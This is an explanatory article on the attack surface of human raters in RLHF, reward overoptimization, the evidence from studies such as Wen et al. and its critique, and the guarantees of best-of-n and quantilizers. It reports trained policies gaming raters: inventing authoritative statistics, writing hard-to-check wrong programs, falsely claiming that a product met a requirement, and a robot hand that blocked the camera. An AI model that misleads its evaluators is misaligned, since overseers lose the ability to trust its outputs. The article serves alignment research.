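# Reducing the attack surface of human evaluators in alignment training

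## What makes human raters exploitable in training, and what could be changed?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness, because most people can still say which of two answers they prefer. People who make these judgments for a living are called *raters*. The method's weakness is that it rewards a model for winning raters' approval, even when the answer doesn't deserve it. An *exploit* is a feature of an output, such as a confident tone, that improves the rater's verdict without improving the quality being judged. A rater's *attack surface* is all the ways an output can change the verdict other than by being better.

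*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey by Casper, Davies and colleagues, traces the idea of learning goals from choices to revealed preference theory in economics. A 2017 paper by Christiano and others popularized the current form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and by 2023 it was the main way of preparing language models such as GPT-4 and Claude for release. Laboratories have since added other training signals, such as verifiers for answers that can be checked. But most advice that people ask of a chatbot is open-ended, and ByteDance's Seed1.5 Thinking, which uses verifiers, keeps a learned model of preferences for open-ended tasks, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

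### From verdicts to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at OpenAI in unusual detail. The team hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much the raters would like a given output for a given prompt.

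In the last step, the *policy* (the model in training, seen as a distribution over possible outputs for each prompt) answered about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. This step used no human labels, so the raters influenced the policy only through the reward model's predictions of their judgments.

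Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT also made things up about half as often (21% of the time against 41%). Approval and quality often rise together. But Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own labelers and researchers.

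### Five minutes with a medical answer

A rater with five minutes and no medical training might have to choose between two answers about the starting dose of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. One answer confidently gives a single dose, with tidy reasons. The other explains that the dose depends on the patient's kidney function and other medications, and suggests asking a pharmacist. The confident answer is dangerous for a patient with weak kidneys. But the rater does a quick search, sees that people do take that dose, finds the confident answer more useful and chooses it.

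The rater's choice enters the dataset as a judgment of quality. The reward model is trained only on text and these judgments, and over thousands of comparisons a confident tone may predict the judgments fairly well. Relying on tone is reasonable at first. Casper and colleagues point out that if confidence and correctness are correlated in the original model's outputs, the reward model will learn that sounding confident is good. Training against that reward then makes confident answers more common whether or not they are correct, which weakens the original correlation. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

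Real working conditions come close to the example. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that people reviewing the chatbot's answers faced deadlines as short as three minutes, some for as little as $14 an hour, on subjects in which they had no specific expertise, from medication doses to state laws. Their instructions included an example about the right dosage of lisinopril, and told them that they did not need to perform "a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. The blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which a rater on Google's Gemini said her time to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15. Another rater, quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, worked under similar pressure on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

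Google has said that such ratings do not directly affect its models, and it told Bloomberg that some of the worried workers may have been rating tone and presentation, not accuracy. The workers' accounts are therefore good evidence of how raters work, but weak evidence of how any one rating affected Bard or Gemini. The pipeline that OpenAI published, by contrast, shows clearly how ratings affect the model being trained.

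### Two kinds of error

When the firm answer wins, either the reward model or the rater may be at fault. A *prediction error* occurs when the reward model gives a high score to an answer that the rater would have rejected. A *rater error* occurs when the reward model correctly predicts the rater's verdict, but the verdict is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) makes the same distinction using three rewards: actual correctness, as untimed experts would establish it; the rating a person gives under time pressure; and the automatic score that imitates such ratings during training.

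Gross errors in a reward model's predictions are easy to spot. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without a penalty for straying from their starting point often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, *judge models*, which are language models that score outputs in place of a human rater, can reward responses that contain only punctuation. Milder errors are harder to notice. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, even past the point where any reader would prefer a longer answer.

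When raters mistakenly reward bad work, it looks like good work to them. In the standard example, researchers used human feedback on flat images of a scene to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked just like grasping to the raters.

Developers can reduce a reward model's prediction errors by training a larger model, collecting more comparisons, or gathering fresh ones on the policy's latest outputs. Combining several reward models also reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. None of these methods helps with the dosage answer. More labels from hurried raters would contain more approvals of the firm answer, and a reward model that predicted those approvals perfectly would reproduce the mistake. Testing the finished policy on similar raters would not reveal the mistake either, because the test would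 rely on the same approval as the training.

An incidental result from Wen and colleagues suggests how little room a better imitation may leave. To mimic people checking computer programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of its tests. This crude score correlated with their human raters' verdicts at 0.59, where one rater's verdicts correlated with another's at 0.63. Actual correctness managed only 0.49. The stand-in was already almost as close to a rater as a second rater would be, and a good part of what was wrong lay between the raters and the truth. (Whether training of this kind makes models better at misleading people is a matter of dispute.)

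In 2023, Casper and colleagues made a related distinction between problems that better methodology could fix and "fundamental" ones that no form of RLHF could fully overcome. They considered mistakes caused by haste, inattention or limited information fixable. They considered it a fundamental problem that people can be misled and their evaluations gamed. They also doubted that more time alone would be enough for raters to judge hard material well, citing an experiment in which evaluators with no time limit still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. On this view, a defence can reduce the damage but cannot make approval equivalent to quality.

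### How selection turns rare errors into common ones

A scoring error does little harm while the outputs that trigger it are rare, but training makes them more common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this process as compression followed by amplification: an evaluator reduces a complex goal to one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same score, and strong optimization then pushes the model towards whichever of them earns it most easily.

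Researchers measure this with two scores. The *proxy score* is what training optimizes, usually the reward model's score. The *gold score* is a more trustworthy measure of quality that training does not use. *Overoptimization* is training past the point where the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

The simplest kind of optimization is *best-of-n*: draw n outputs from the model, score them all and keep the highest. The model itself does not change. A toy calculation in Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows what can follow. There are five possible answers. The best one has a true quality of 0.9 and turns up in 16% of draws. A bad one, with a true quality of 0.1, turns up once in 200, but the scorer mistakenly gives it full marks. For the lisinopril question, the bad one might be an unusually persuasive wrong dose. Wahi's probabilities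 imply these averages:

| Outputs drawn per question (n) | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selection mostly finds the good answer with up to about eight draws. With a hundred draws, quality is lower than with no selection, but a developer watching only the proxy score would see steady progress.

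In best-of-n, the number n sets the strength of selection. For training that alters the model, researchers measure strength by the *KL divergence* between the trained policy and the *base distribution*, the outputs the model would produce before selection or further training. KL divergence expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another, measured in nats. At one nat, a typical output from the new distribution is about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the old one, and every further nat multiplies that factor by 2.7. Keeping the best of 1,000 outputs amounts to about 6 nats, and the best of 60,000 to about 10.

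Those two figures come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which first charted the rise and fall of the gold score in detail. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats that experiment as the closest forerunner of its own work. Because human labels were too expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of humans and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Their gold score is therefore a simulated rater's verdict, whereas Wen and colleagues' gold labels record whether the answer was correct. The fall Gao and colleagues measured is entirely due to prediction error. They say the study's main limitation is that it leaves out the other kind of error, where labelers choose what only appears to match their intent.

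### Four things a designer controls

Designers control how strongly training optimizes for raters' approval and how the rating task is set up, though they can do little about human psychology. They can intervene at four points.

| What the designer controls | In the lisinopril example | Defences that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly training selects for approval | How many drafts compete, or how far the policy may move from its base distribution | A small n; early stopping; a penalty on KL divergence; a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of outputs |
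| What the rater sees | A page of fluent argument, or only the dose and its source | Limits on length, style and interaction; at the extreme a *low-bandwidth overseer*, who may only see inputs from a set small enough to be checked for attacks |
| What question the rater answers | "Which is better?", or "Does the answer mention kidney function?" | A *rubric*, a list of separately judged requirements called *criteria* |
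| Which raters answer | One hurried contractor, or several people whom the policy cannot anticipate | Pooling verdicts; rotating raters; assigning them at random |

Limiting selection is the only one of these that works without anyone knowing where the error is. It restrains the search for both prediction errors and rater errors, but it also restrains the search for better answers, and it doesn't protect against an exploit that is already common. Wahi's paper includes a second scorer whose largest error is on a worthless answer that makes up half of the base distribution. With that scorer, keeping the better-scoring of two drafts cuts average quality from 0.31 to 0.18. Similarly, if half of a model's drafts already leave out the kidneys and raters like them that way, keeping n small doesn't help.

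Showing raters less is meant to reduce their errors, since an argument that never reaches a rater cannot sway them. But showing them too little can also cause errors, as it did with the robot hand. A rater who sees only the dose, without the patient's circumstances, would be in the same position.

How raters are questioned matters even without any attempt to persuade them. Casper and colleagues describe a case with two kinds of output. Raters always recognize that the first is worth 1. The second is worth 10, but raters recognize this only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. They therefore value the second kind at 4 on average, but it loses 60% of head-to-head comparisons, so training on preferences favours the first. Asking raters about particular merits can make them less likely to overlook those merits, though the list may omit the one that matters.

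Choosing raters and combining their judgments can cancel an individual's slip, but not a mistake that most of them share, and Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across annotators. Combining reward models is no substitute, because models trained on the same hurried verdicts all learn the same rater error. It is also unclear what counts as a mistake when qualified people disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found agreement of only 0.087 on one factor, boundaries, when experts rated AI responses about mental health. The measure, an intraclass correlation, is near 1 when ratings depend on the response and near 0 when they depend on the rater or on chance. Disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. Averaging the experts' scores yields a single training label, but that label may match no expert's actual judgment.

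## How can one tell whether raters have become harder to exploit?

A defence can look successful before any policy has been trained against it. Suppose a developer gives raters ten minutes instead of five for the lisinopril question, and raters who used to pick the answer with the confident single dose now catch the mistake. That answer came from a policy trained against raters who had five minutes. Once the policy is trained against raters who have ten, it may learn to give wrong answers that pass the longer check as easily as the old ones passed the shorter one.

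A convincing test uses outputs from a policy that has trained against the raters with the defence in place, or against a scorer that imitates them. The experimenters need correct answers that the raters can't see, because otherwise they can only compare one set of opinions with another. They also need a second policy, trained in the same way but without the defence, and judged on the same questions under the same time limit. Without this comparison, a low error rate might only mean that the questions were easy.

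*RLHS* (2025) compared two versions of Llama-2-7b, a small open model, trained on a marketplace task. One version learned from users' immediate satisfaction. Satisfaction rose steadily while real utility to users fell sharply, so satisfaction scores alone would have hidden the damage. This version also learned to claim falsely that a product met a requirement for 8K resolution. The other version learned from hindsight feedback, given after a simulation of what followed, and real utility rose throughout training.

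### Counting the wrong answers that get through

The rater's *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts as correct. It measures exploitation more directly than approval does, since approval mixes wrong answers with right ones. Take a policy that answers 100 questions and gets exactly half of them right, both before and after training:

| | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Approval | False positive rate | Correct verdicts |
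|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| After training | 40 | 32 | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| After training, raters told to be suspicious | 20 | 12 | 32% | 24% | 58% |

Training raises approval by 12 points without making the policy right more often. The whole gain comes from raters approving more wrong answers, but a developer would read it as progress.

The last row shows that the false positive rate can mislead on its own. Suspicious raters accept far fewer wrong answers, but they also reject 30 of the 50 right ones, and their verdicts are correct no more often than without the warning. Anyone reporting on a defence should give the error rates for both wrong and right answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a score that raters cannot raise by simply accepting or rejecting everything. It sorts answers by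 whether they are right and by whether a rater could tell from the answer alone, then averages the rater's accuracy over the four groups, so accepting everything earns 0.5, the same as guessing.

The false positive rate also depends on which questions are included. If training makes a policy more accurate, the questions it still gets wrong are probably the hard ones, where raters make mistakes more easily. The rate could then rise even if the policy has not become more persuasive. Wen and colleagues avoided this by computing the rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

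### Human raters before and after training

Their experiment used two tasks. In QuALITY, the policy was given questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) each. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. The other task, APPS, used programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

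The correct answers came from several people working without a time limit and, for the programs, from an average of 34 tests each. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. Correctness barely changed in any setting, but the raters' verdicts did:

| Task and training score | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
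|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained on verdicts about this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, Wen and colleagues report that the false positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS, a relative increase of about 60% in both cases. On QuALITY, raters choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

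The raters' effort did not fall after training. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes both before and after, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds against 540). Yet between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after training. The policy's outputs had changed. Before training, its invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while afterwards it invented statistics that raters found authoritative. Its programs also became harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests. One wrong program from the trained policy passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear structure let the rater find the error.

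As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on actual correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. Because the control used the same reinforcement learning, this suggests that the flawed training score caused the larger rise.

The study tested no protection for raters, so it serves here as a baseline. Each false positive rate is based on about 100 wrong answers, so sampling error alone can shift a rate of 65% by about nine points either way. A similar study of this size could clearly detect a 24-point jump, but not a five-point drop produced by a defence.

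### The missing story

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The human raters had the whole passage, but on QuALITY the reward model scored each answer and argument during training without seeing any of it, so it could reward only what sounded right. The policy saw the story, but cut to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened stories, so the policy could do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained policy gave the same letter for about 98% of questions.

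They then repaired one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy reached just over 70%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell, entirely to the missing information. Their own results don't quite support that. When they shortened the stories again but kept the new model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the pattern did not return. The new model or the new prompts had already removed it, but Chandna and colleagues did not test which. They also did not repeat the human study, so they have no false positive rate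 to compare with the original one.

The faults they found in the programming task were milder. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on the policy's programs may have favoured dense code that people find hard to read. They did no retraining for this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

The original team replied that they had deliberately limited what the reward model could see. They argued that raters with little time can't check a long article either, and that earlier oversight experiments had also kept the passage from judges. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had built flaws into the scoring but had never prompted the policy to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception, and they stood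 by calling the result unintended.

Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier experiments had other sources of help, and that the 2024 paper doesn't mention withholding the story. The objection is mostly fair. An appendix table lists no passage among the reward model's inputs, but it lists none among the policy's either, and the policy did receive part of one. The reply also fits poorly with the human study, where hurried raters could at least look up a quotation.

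Nobody has contradicted the human measurements, which show that people with the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after the policy was trained. But on QuALITY, the policy had trained against a scorer that could not tell right answers from wrong ones, so this result is weak evidence about RLHF with a well-informed scorer, and the 24-point figure should not serve as an estimate for commercial systems. The programming result is stronger because the scorer ran the programs, though on only two tests. Even the critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on their users' feedback.

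Some support comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared versions of Tulu 3.1 8B, an open model with a different training pipeline, before and after preference training. They selected wrong answers to school mathematics problems that judge models had accepted when shown only the answer. When the judges also read the model's worked solution, they caught 71.7% of these errors from the version before preference training and 60.2% from the version after it. This matches the direction of the human result, although the judges here were all models.

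### Do raters notice when their choice changes?

Known answers are expensive, but asking raters to explain their verdicts may not be a reliable substitute, because a sensible explanation doesn't necessarily show that the rater looked properly. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed participants the response they had rejected, labelled as their selection, and asked for their reasons. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none.

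One participant chose a response explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the rejected response as the participant's choice. That response describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". When participants missed a swap like this, their justifications were as long as those for their real choices and took as much time to write. Psychologists call this effect *choice blindness*, and had earlier found it with photographs of faces, where people missed 87% of the swaps.

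The experiment counts against using written reasons as a substitute for known answers, but it doesn't show that the original choices were bad. An ordinary pipeline records the first click, and nobody swaps it afterwards. Many of the pairs may have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Also, 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, in some cases only in a questionnaire at the end. There was no trained policy and no correct answer, so the experiment measures how firmly raters hold a verdict rather than how easily an output can mislead them.

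### People, reward models and judge models

The best evidence about a defence comes from studies in which human raters judge questions with known answers, because these studies directly measure the verdicts that the defence should protect. But a volunteer's first ten verdicts may not resemble those an employee gives after a thousand, and the policy may have trained against a poor imitation of the raters, as on QuALITY. The need for known answers also limits such studies to subjects like code, mathematics and reading comprehension. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* points out that where qualified people disagree, as they do about mental health, a benchmark built on their ratings measures agreement with some of them rather than quality.

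Reward models standing in for raters are the next best evidence. They are trained on human verdicts, and researchers can run them often enough to track how quickly selection leads to outputs that exploit a scorer's mistakes. However, they can't reveal rater error, a limitation that also applies to the experiments of Gao and colleagues. If a reward model has learned a mistake from its raters, a policy that exploits that mistake will appear to improve.

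The usual check on a reward model, its accuracy at predicting people's choices, is not very sensitive to wrong labels. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected labels for a random part of a standard dataset, then trained reward models on it. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. With half of them swapped, the labels carried no information about people's preferences, and using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses did not improve the gold score, even though the reward model's own scores rose. The gold score came from another reward model trained on the original labels, so it did not measure the effect of any mistakes the original raters had made.

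Judge models are the weakest evidence of whether raters have become harder to exploit, because they were not fitted to the raters in question and may be fooled by different things. Zhu and colleagues had 19 students and three judge models assess answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.065 when the judges replied at once from the bare answer, 0.481 when they could reason first, and 0.501 when they saw the worked solution. Seeing the solution raised the judges' accuracy from 55% to 85%. The students showed no similar gain. Their accuracy went from 84% to 81%, a difference too small to mean much with 19 people. An experimenter who used only judge models that replied at once would have concluded that worked solutions greatly help raters.

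Human raters and the judge model also agreed only weakly in *Beyond Belief* (2026), where two people rated the trustworthiness of 180 claims. When a claim the judge had accepted was compared with one it had rejected, the human ratings favoured the accepted claim about 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. Agreement was weak partly because the two people differed a good deal from each other.

Adding more judge models is a poor remedy because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialized grading model made 92 errors on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Judge models also have weaknesses that a study of people might never reveal. Nine of the fifteen that Wu tested almost always objected when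 calmly and falsely told that they had preferred the other response. But when the experimenter said the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model gave way in 91.4% of cases.

Results from models sometimes carry over to people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a policy from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. The policy earned reward for convincing a smaller judge model, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. They retrained the judge in each round to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Over the rounds, people checking the solutions under a time limit became more accurate on the helpful ones and less accurate on the sneaky ones, so solutions that convinced the small judge also tended to convince them.

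The same experiments by Kirchner and colleagues complicate a reassuring result from Wen and colleagues, who found in a control that training on correctness did little to mislead raters. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the policy became very accurate, but people found its solutions harder to check. When they also rewarded convincing the small judge model, the solutions stayed readable but were somewhat less accurate. They were surprised that the judge model matched people. They showed this for only one kind of problem, and they had to run the human study to establish it.

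## What does capping selection strength guarantee?

Capping selection strength puts a mathematical bound on how many times more often an output can appear after selection than before. The bound holds however persuasive the output is and whoever scores it, which no test on raters can guarantee. But it limits only the relative increase, so how useful it is depends on what the base distribution contained.

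### How far best-of-n can amplify an output

Best-of-n can select an output only if the model draws it. If the output has probability p on each draw, the chance that it appears at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most n × p. So best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times as likely as under the base distribution. The same bound applies to any class of outputs, such as all answers about lisinopril that invent a clinical guideline.

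*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-n sampling returns a given output. It is the output's probability under the base model multiplied by two factors. The first is the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher, raised to the power n − 1, which shrinks quickly for low-scoring outputs. The second lies between 1 and n, and is close to n when the model is unlikely to draw the same output twice. A rare exploit that outscores everything else is therefore almost n times as likely as under the base model.

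Take an exploit that always wins and turns up once in 10,000 base outputs:

| Selection | Largest possible factor | Chance of selecting the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 0.16% |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Best of 10,000 | 10,000 | 63% |

Theorists use similar cases to show how badly best-of-n can do. A proof in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) relies on a reward model that misjudges responses the base model rarely generates. These responses appear among the n samples only when n is relatively large.

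Meanwhile, the benefit of a larger n levels off. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n output can outscore a single fresh draw at most n/(n+1) of the time. That ceiling is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 1,000. Going from 16 draws to 1,000 raises the ceiling by about six percentage points but makes the exploit about sixty times as likely.

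### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

Researchers usually report the strength of best-of-n as a KL divergence, using the formula log n − (n−1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. The derivation replaces each output's score with its rank u, from 0 for the worst base output to 1 for the best. All ranks are equally likely under the base distribution. Best-of-n multiplies the probability density of rank u by n × u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. This equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. For n = 16, the result is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats.

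Many papers, including Gao and colleagues', treat the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the probability of the good output, however large n is, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

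The formula is nearly exact when every output is rare. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For 16 long answers, each with a probability of at most one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. The original proof assumed that no two outputs share a score. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) credit their coauthor Youssef Mroueh with similar bounds that don't need this assumption.

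KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay close to the base distribution on average and still produce one output far more often than the base model does. This is a bigger problem for a safety argument than overstating the divergence, which is harmless. Training with a KL penalty can have this effect because the optimal policy multiplies each output's base probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1.

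Suppose the reward model gives 1 to the one-in-10,000 exploit and 0 to everything else. With β at about 0.12, the ideal policy has a divergence of 1.84 nats, the same as the formula gives for best-of-16. But that policy produces the exploit about 26% of the time, while best-of-16 selects it only 0.16% of the time. The difference arises because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so an exploit with a very high score is no more likely to be selected than one that barely ranks first. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n more robust to flawed rewards than standard RLHF.

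### Quantilizers and their theorem

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, she wanted an alternative to agents that maximize goals that omit some of what their operators care about. Such a maximizer might make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

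A quantilizer ranks a model's outputs by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and samples from that fraction in proportion to base probability. Every output above the cut-off becomes exactly 1/q times as likely as before, and outputs below it never appear. An output that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is at most 1/q times its base probability.

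With q = 0.01, the exploit's probability rises from 0.01% to at most 1%. A developer could approximate this by drawing 1,000 outputs and picking one of the top ten at random. The 1,000 outputs contain 0.1 exploits on average, and each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the probability of selecting an exploit is again at most 1%. Always picking the best output instead would select the exploit 9.5% of the time.

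GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization*, last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is fair for an agent choosing among all possible plans, since nobody has a good distribution of plans to sample from. But a language model already provides a distribution of answers, and sampling from it is easy unless q is very small.

Taylor's theorem concerns costs that the score leaves out. Let D(y) be the base probability of output y, Q(y) the quantilizer's probability, and c(y) any cost that is never negative. The proof takes three steps:

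1. For every output, Q(y) ≤ D(y)/q.
2. Because c(y) is not negative, Q(y)c(y) ≤ D(y)c(y)/q.
3. Adding this up over all outputs, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost.

Picking from the top tenth can therefore do at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as sampling from the base distribution directly, and picking from the top hundredth at most 100 times as much. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which outputs cause it. The same proof works for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q.

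The quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any selector with this guarantee. If a selector makes some output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and that output carries all the cost, the selector's expected cost exceeds the limit. So a selector that meets the guarantee for every possible cost must keep every output within the cap. The highest-scoring way to do this is to give the top output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

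In practice, the quantilizer has only a small advantage over best-of-n. With a cap of 100, its picks average the 99.5th percentile of the base distribution by score, compared with about the 99th for best-of-100. The quantilizer is also optimal with respect to the proxy score and the worst possible cost, both of which may differ from what a particular developer faces.

### Choosing the fraction

Suppose that 5% of base outputs are good answers, that the one-in-10,000 exploit scores above them, and that everything else is mediocre and scores lower. The right fraction then lies in a fairly wide band:

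| Fraction kept (q) | Good answers | Exploits | Mediocre answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.02% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The fraction must be small enough to exclude mediocre answers but large enough to include more than exploits. If good answers were ten times rarer than the exploit, no fraction would work, because the quantilizer would have to keep all the exploits to reach any good answers. At least ten of every eleven picks from the high scorers would then be exploits. Limiting selection cannot fix this, because the fault is in the scorer.

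One alternative is to pick among all outputs whose score is within, say, 5% of the maximum. This keeps out mediocre answers but removes the cap on selection strength. If only exploits score that high, the selector will pick an exploit every time. Another objection is that quantilizing amounts to limiting how many bits an optimizer may output. How serious that objection is depends on how much harm a short output can do.

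Best-of-n involves the same trade-off. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures a base model by its *response coverage*, the average number of draws it needs to produce an optimal response. In the example above, a good answer takes 20 draws on average, so best-of-16 produces no good answer 44% of the time. Best-of-100 reduces that to 0.6% but picks the exploit in 1% of cases. A cap works well when good answers are much more common than exploits, but a developer cannot tell from the proxy score alone whether they are.

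Aminian and colleagues study a softer version of best-of-n that draws n outputs and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. It has the same cap of n, because the chosen output must still be among the draws, but it doesn't always pick an exploit it has drawn. Their analysis and tests suggest that softer selection helps most when the proxy reward is poor.

### When the score can also be too low

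Taylor's theorem counts only costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens when the score can also miss benefits. He defines true quality as the score plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages no worse than −k over the base distribution. The idea is that people who demonstrate a task may forget to write down some requirement, but will usually meet it in what they do. The best strategy then depends on how the score can be wrong:

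| Possible errors in the score | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Too high by any amount, never too low | Quantilize | Average score of the top fraction q, minus k/q |
| Too high by at most c, too low by any amount | Maximize the score or copy the base distribution, whichever guarantees more | Highest score minus c, or average base score minus k |
| Too high or too low by any amount | Copy the base distribution | Average base score minus k |

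Quantilizing suits a rater who overrates some wrong answers but never underrates a right one. Even then, the guarantee weakens quickly as selection gets stronger. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the rater's scores are too high by 0.01 on average over the base distribution. If we keep the top tenth of answers, these errors can lower average quality by up to 0.1. If we keep the top hundredth, they can lower it by up to 1, which is the whole scale, so nothing is guaranteed.

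Real raters also underrate good answers, as in Casper and colleagues' case, where raters usually missed the value of the better output. These hidden benefits can offset hidden losses in the base average. If half of the base outputs are worth 1 more than their score and half are worth 1 less, the average error is zero, yet a quantilizer may pick only from the overrated half. Carey shows that when the score can be too low by at most c, the guarantee loses a further (1−q)c/q. For q = 0.1 and c = 0.1, this further loss is 0.9 of the scale.

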